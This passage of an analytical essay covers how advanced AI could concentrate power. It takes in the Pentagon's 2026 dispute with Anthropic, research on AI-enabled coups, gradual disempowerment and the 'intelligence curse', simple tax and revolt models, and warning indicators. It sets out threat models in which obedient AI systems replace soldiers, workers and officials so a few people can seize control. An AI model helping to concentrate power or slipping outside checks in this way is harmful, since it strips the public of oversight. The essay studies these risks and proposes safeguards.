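Hegseth took a step in this direction in January 2026, when he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. A company that agreed would let the government decide how to use its AI within the law. The dispute that followed also showed three obstacles to a merger: one developer refused, a court protected it from the worst of the punishment, and the Pentagon had to choose between several competing companies. All three would have to weaken for Carvalho's scenario to happen.

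Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship between states and AI companies as a fight that only one can win. They sort actions into four kinds, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. All four occurred in the Anthropic case. The company strengthened the military by supplying Claude but restricted it by withholding two uses. The government strengthened the company with clearances and contracts, then tried to cut it off. The scheme helps show that a company can be the government's partner and opponent in the same year, but it can't be used to predict which side will prevail. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that their evidence comes from a few great powers.

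Smaller countries have less to bargain with. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry produced 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and they argue that a company could deter regulation there just by threatening to move. They also compare technology companies' market values with the GDP of small countries, which is misleading because a market value is the price of the whole company and GDP is one year's production. The threat to leave is credible without that comparison. A Singaporean who dislikes an American developer's rules can complain to their government, but it has no authority over the developer's head office.

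Americans who object to a developer's power can now ask the government to restrain it, and those who fear the government can hope that a developer will refuse its demands. If the government and a developer merged and shared the same models, revenue and secrets, each would have a reason to protect the other. Britain came close to this in 1767, when ministers began to draw £400,000 a year from the East India Company's success in Bengal, and they seriously regulated the Company only after the money ran short.

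## Whether AI makes public cooperation unnecessary

A government and an AI developer that protected each other would still need people to work for them, pay them and carry out their orders. Hume and La Boétie thought this need gives the many some power over the few. Several recent writers argue that AI could end the need by doing the work of anyone who might refuse.

### People who can refuse

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders matters only if their leaders can't easily replace them. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government found other commanders who would.

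Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make everyone easy to replace. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs and obeyed only one person, that person would not have to win anyone over, as Hume's sultan had to win over his mamluks. Strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could even discard the allies who had helped him take power.

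Davidson and colleagues think this could happen in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt it. Their argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. They describe such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025, when they wrote.

### Versions without a coup

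Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote that report, thinks seizures of power are less central to the danger than Davidson does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she gave more weight to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening around them. She imagined a United States that still holds elections after nobody has a job. The parties use biased AI from big technology companies to choose candidates, so the candidates approve of those companies. The candidates compete by offering better handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide the country's foreign policy and investments.

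These voters accept the arrangement in exchange for a benefit, and some may approve of it. But the people in charge would lose little if the voters changed their minds. On this account, AI could make elections and public acceptance unimportant without abolishing either.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments without anyone planning it. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both need human work to function. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. If companies and governments all give in to this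 pressure, people lose influence everywhere, and some of it may pass to AI systems rather than to any group of humans. Opposition would be hard to organise because no single ruler would be responsible.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Once AI brings in the money, a government has less reason to pay for schools, and a company has less reason to treat its staff well. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly.

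Carvalho thinks the loss would go deeper, because AI could end social classes' dependence on each other. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Someone who owned capable robots would need none of these people. In one of his examples, a family converts its car factory to make robots that clean its house and grow its food. The family then sells nothing and pays no wages, so a sales or income tax would collect nothing from it.

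Drago and Laine expect governments to fund themselves by taxing AI companies, whereas Carvalho doubts governments could collect enough. But a government could still tax the owners' land, robots or electricity, so Carvalho's conclusion also requires the owners to have become strong enough to resist such a tax.

### How much a ruler would take

Olson's stationary bandit took only half of what his subjects produced because a higher tax would have made them work less. The following example, which does not come from the writers above, only illustrates how machines could change his decision. Suppose that a share s of the district's output depends on people's effort, and machines produce the rest regardless of the tax. At a tax rate of t, output is 100(1 − st) and the ruler's revenue is 100t(1 − st). Revenue peaks where its slope, 100(1 − 2st), is zero, so his best tax rate is 1/(2s). If that exceeds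 100%, he takes everything.

| Share of output that depends on people | Best tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 67% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 100% | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The ruler starts taking everything well before full automation. When half of output still depends on people, his best choice is already to seize all that the machines produce and let the people stop working.

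This harsh result holds only if he must set a single tax rate for people and machines. If he could tax machines separately, he would take all of their output and go back to taking half of what people produce. With s at 50%, he would then collect 62.5 and people would keep 12.5, leaving both better off. But people would still keep less as machines took over, with only 2.5 left when s was 10%.

The ruler would also have less reason to make people productive, a problem known as the intelligence curse. Suppose that he taxes people and machines separately, and that schools costing him 3 would raise what people produce by a fifth. If all output depended on people, he would collect an extra 5 in tax, so he would build the schools. He would not build them if only a quarter of output depended on people, because he would then collect only an extra 1.25.

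The example leaves out revolt, rival rulers and goodwill. People left with nothing have little to lose by rebelling. They might also move to a neighbouring ruler who took less, though he would have no financial reason to welcome them if he had machines too. And some rulers do not want their subjects to starve, even when feeding them earns nothing.

Oil states show how much these omissions matter. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Revenue alone cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats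 build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

Drago and Laine attribute Norway's escape from the resource curse to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil, which would be good news for other established democracies. Hadshar suggests a less comforting explanation, that Norway may simply depend less on oil. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all government revenue to come from AI eventually. A commenter on the series' LessWrong page objected that countries such as Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. That is fair, and political scientists disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. The experience of the oil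 states makes the intelligence curse plausible but isn't enough to predict it.

### Promises made under threat

Oman's welfare state was a concession, and rulers can withdraw concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their account, elites feared revolution but could not prevent it with money alone, because paying people now does not commit anyone to paying them later. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, stresses that the threat is often temporary. The poor may be able to rise up during a crisis but not in ordinary years, and they know the rich have less reason to pay once the crisis is over.

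Suppose a revolution would be worth 40 to the poor over the next ten years, and they could revolt only in a crisis year, such as this one. The rich promise them 10 a year, or 100 in total. If the poor believed the promise, they would not revolt. But they expect the rich to pay only in crisis years, and the chance of a crisis in each of the next nine years is one in ten. The promise is therefore worth only 19 to them (10 now and an average of 1 a year afterwards), so they revolt. If they had the vote and could use it to get just 5 a year, they would expect 50 in total and accept. The rich would rather give them the vote than lose everything.

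The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize, calls this a commitment problem, meaning that an elite's promise is often not credible because it has an incentive to break the promise later.

The revolutions of 1848 provide some evidence for the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after uprisings in France and parts of Germany. One study of voting reform in Europe used revolutions abroad to measure how threatened a government felt, and found that they made reform at home more likely. Other economists put more weight on competition within the elite, since a politician who expects new voters to support him has his own reason to give them the vote.

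The theory gives people a reason to doubt that a promised dividend from AI companies would last. A company or government may offer one while workers can strike and voters can pass strict laws. If AI later makes strikes harmless and revolt hopeless, nothing in the model would keep the payments going. Carvalho likewise thinks elites would have no incentive to fund a universal basic income once they no longer needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state gains economic leverage over people who live on its payments.

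Drago and Laine do not think people can rely on concessions like Oman's. A government that bought off its people could always return to repression, and it would still have the same reasons to neglect them. They also expect AI to help governments detect rebels and defeat them with drones. Carvalho cites some evidence that this has begun. Researchers found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that the purchases helped suppress unrest.

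The promise of a dividend would be more credible if people received something hard to take back, such as voting shares, while they still had bargaining power. Voting in elections also protects a dividend, as in Alaska, but only as long as people can defend their right to vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, giving people the vote commits the rich to redistribution because the vote is hard to take away again, but an army of obedient machines might make that much easier.

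### What still holds powerful people back

These predictions are about AI that can replace nearly everyone, and employers still need people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, through many earlier waves of automation. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about only a moderate concentration of power. Drago and Laine expect robots to develop more slowly than software, which would leave people doing physical work for longer.

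Partial automation can give some workers more leverage. If AI did most of the work at a power station but the law or the machinery still required twenty operators, those twenty could shut it down by themselves. But twenty people are easier to buy off than two thousand. In Tilly's account, kings bought off their most dangerous nobles in this way, and the peasants gained little from it.

A developer that no longer needed the public would also still face the government's police and soldiers, and armies are usually slow to adopt new technology. Hadshar finds this slowness only partly reassuring, because an army with little practice in checking AI might suddenly rush to deploy it when a rival did. She cites the Manhattan Project, which took about four or five years, as an example of how fast a military can move. The government's monopoly of force protects people much better against a developer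 than against a president, who would command the machines if the army automated. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army, but easier for the army to bypass a company that objects. The Pentagon began to replace Anthropic much as the Chinese government replaced General Xu.

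AI developers' employees can also refuse to cooperate, as OpenAI's staff showed when they helped to restore Sam Altman as chief executive. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

These employees had influence because Google could not easily hire others like them. Drago and Laine note that technology companies have offered staff stock options, free meals and laundry service for the same reason. Two later decisions show the limits of this influence. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. Google may have had other reasons for dropping the promise, but the reversal is consistent with the theory of concessions. Employees may also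 object to some uses of their company's power while approving of the power itself, since many own shares in the company.

Developers are also trying to automate AI research, the work that gives these employees their leverage. If a few executives and many AI systems could build the next model, a protest letter from employees would carry little threat, and fewer people would be able to notice and report wrongdoing. Hadshar points out that there may be no good way for AI systems to blow the whistle in place of employees.

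AI systems might still refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, as Anthropic's constitution already tells Claude to do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and make these safeguards strong enough to withstand the company's senior executives. If this worked, a machine soldier might refuse more reliably than a human one, because it would not fear a court martial. But these safeguards depend on whoever trains the model, so they are a weak check on a developer unless outsiders can confirm what it has done.

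Competition between developers would help customers, and cheap, capable AI would also help small countries and companies. Workers would benefit much less. Carvalho thinks cheap AI would weaken the leading companies, but that the break between social classes could still happen. A clerk whose job an AI can do for a few dollars gains no bargaining power from competition among five AI suppliers, although she may pay less for what she buys. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition contributes to workers' weaker position, because it puts employers who keep people on at a disadvantage.

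The LessWrong commenter raised a different objection, that the intelligence curse seems to require AI that can do every job but is not itself dangerous, owned by a few people who stay roughly equal. AI might instead stop short of replacing everyone, or one project might pull far ahead of the rest. Drago and Laine expect slower and more even progress than some forecasters do, but they have to defend that expectation as well as their claim about incentives.

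Finally, people in power may care about more than revenue. Democracies let retired and disabled people vote and pay them pensions, although most of these people pay less in tax than they receive. Hadshar accepts that values affect who has power, but she would not want to rely on them, because most of the world's people do not live in democracies and beliefs may change quickly when AI writes much of what people read. She also points out that rich countries could prevent many deaths in poor ones at little cost, but give only a tiny part of their wealth in aid to people who cannot vote in their elections.

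Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence after it stops working, but they have relatives who still work, and almost everyone expects to become a pensioner. In a fully automated economy, the owners of AI would have no such reason to imagine themselves in other people's place.

Competition with other countries might push even a benevolent government to depend less on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments have to organise society in ways that let them compete, and that technology changes which ways succeed. Bronze was scarce, so it armed a small elite in chariots, whereas iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth then became more widely spread. If automated armies and economies beat those that depend on people, a government that wanted to keep people essential might have to choose between that aim and its own safety. The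 paper accepts that such pressures do not determine everything, because culture and institutions change slowly.

### Signs that the check is weakening

Some of these claims can be tested before the worst predictions could come true.

| People who can refuse | What would show that their refusal matters less |
|---|---|
| Workers | Strikes fail because AI does the strikers' jobs, and labour's share of GDP falls well below 60% |
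| Taxpayers | A government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies |
| Soldiers and officials | One leader can set a large automated force in motion without anyone else's agreement |
| Developers' employees | A company can build its next model with only a few people who know what it is doing |
| Voters | Governments change at elections, but decisions about who controls AI do not |

Strikes may be the clearest test, because they show whether an employer can manage without its workers. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. He still needed other people to agree to do the work, whereas an employer who could replace that many strikers with software would not.

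To see whether governments still depend on ordinary taxpayers, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that figure rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. The reason for the increase would matter, since a government could also raise company taxes in response to voters' demands. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

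Wages could be a poor warning sign that workers are about to lose their bargaining power. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If that is right, workers' pay could peak just before they lose the power to bargain for it.
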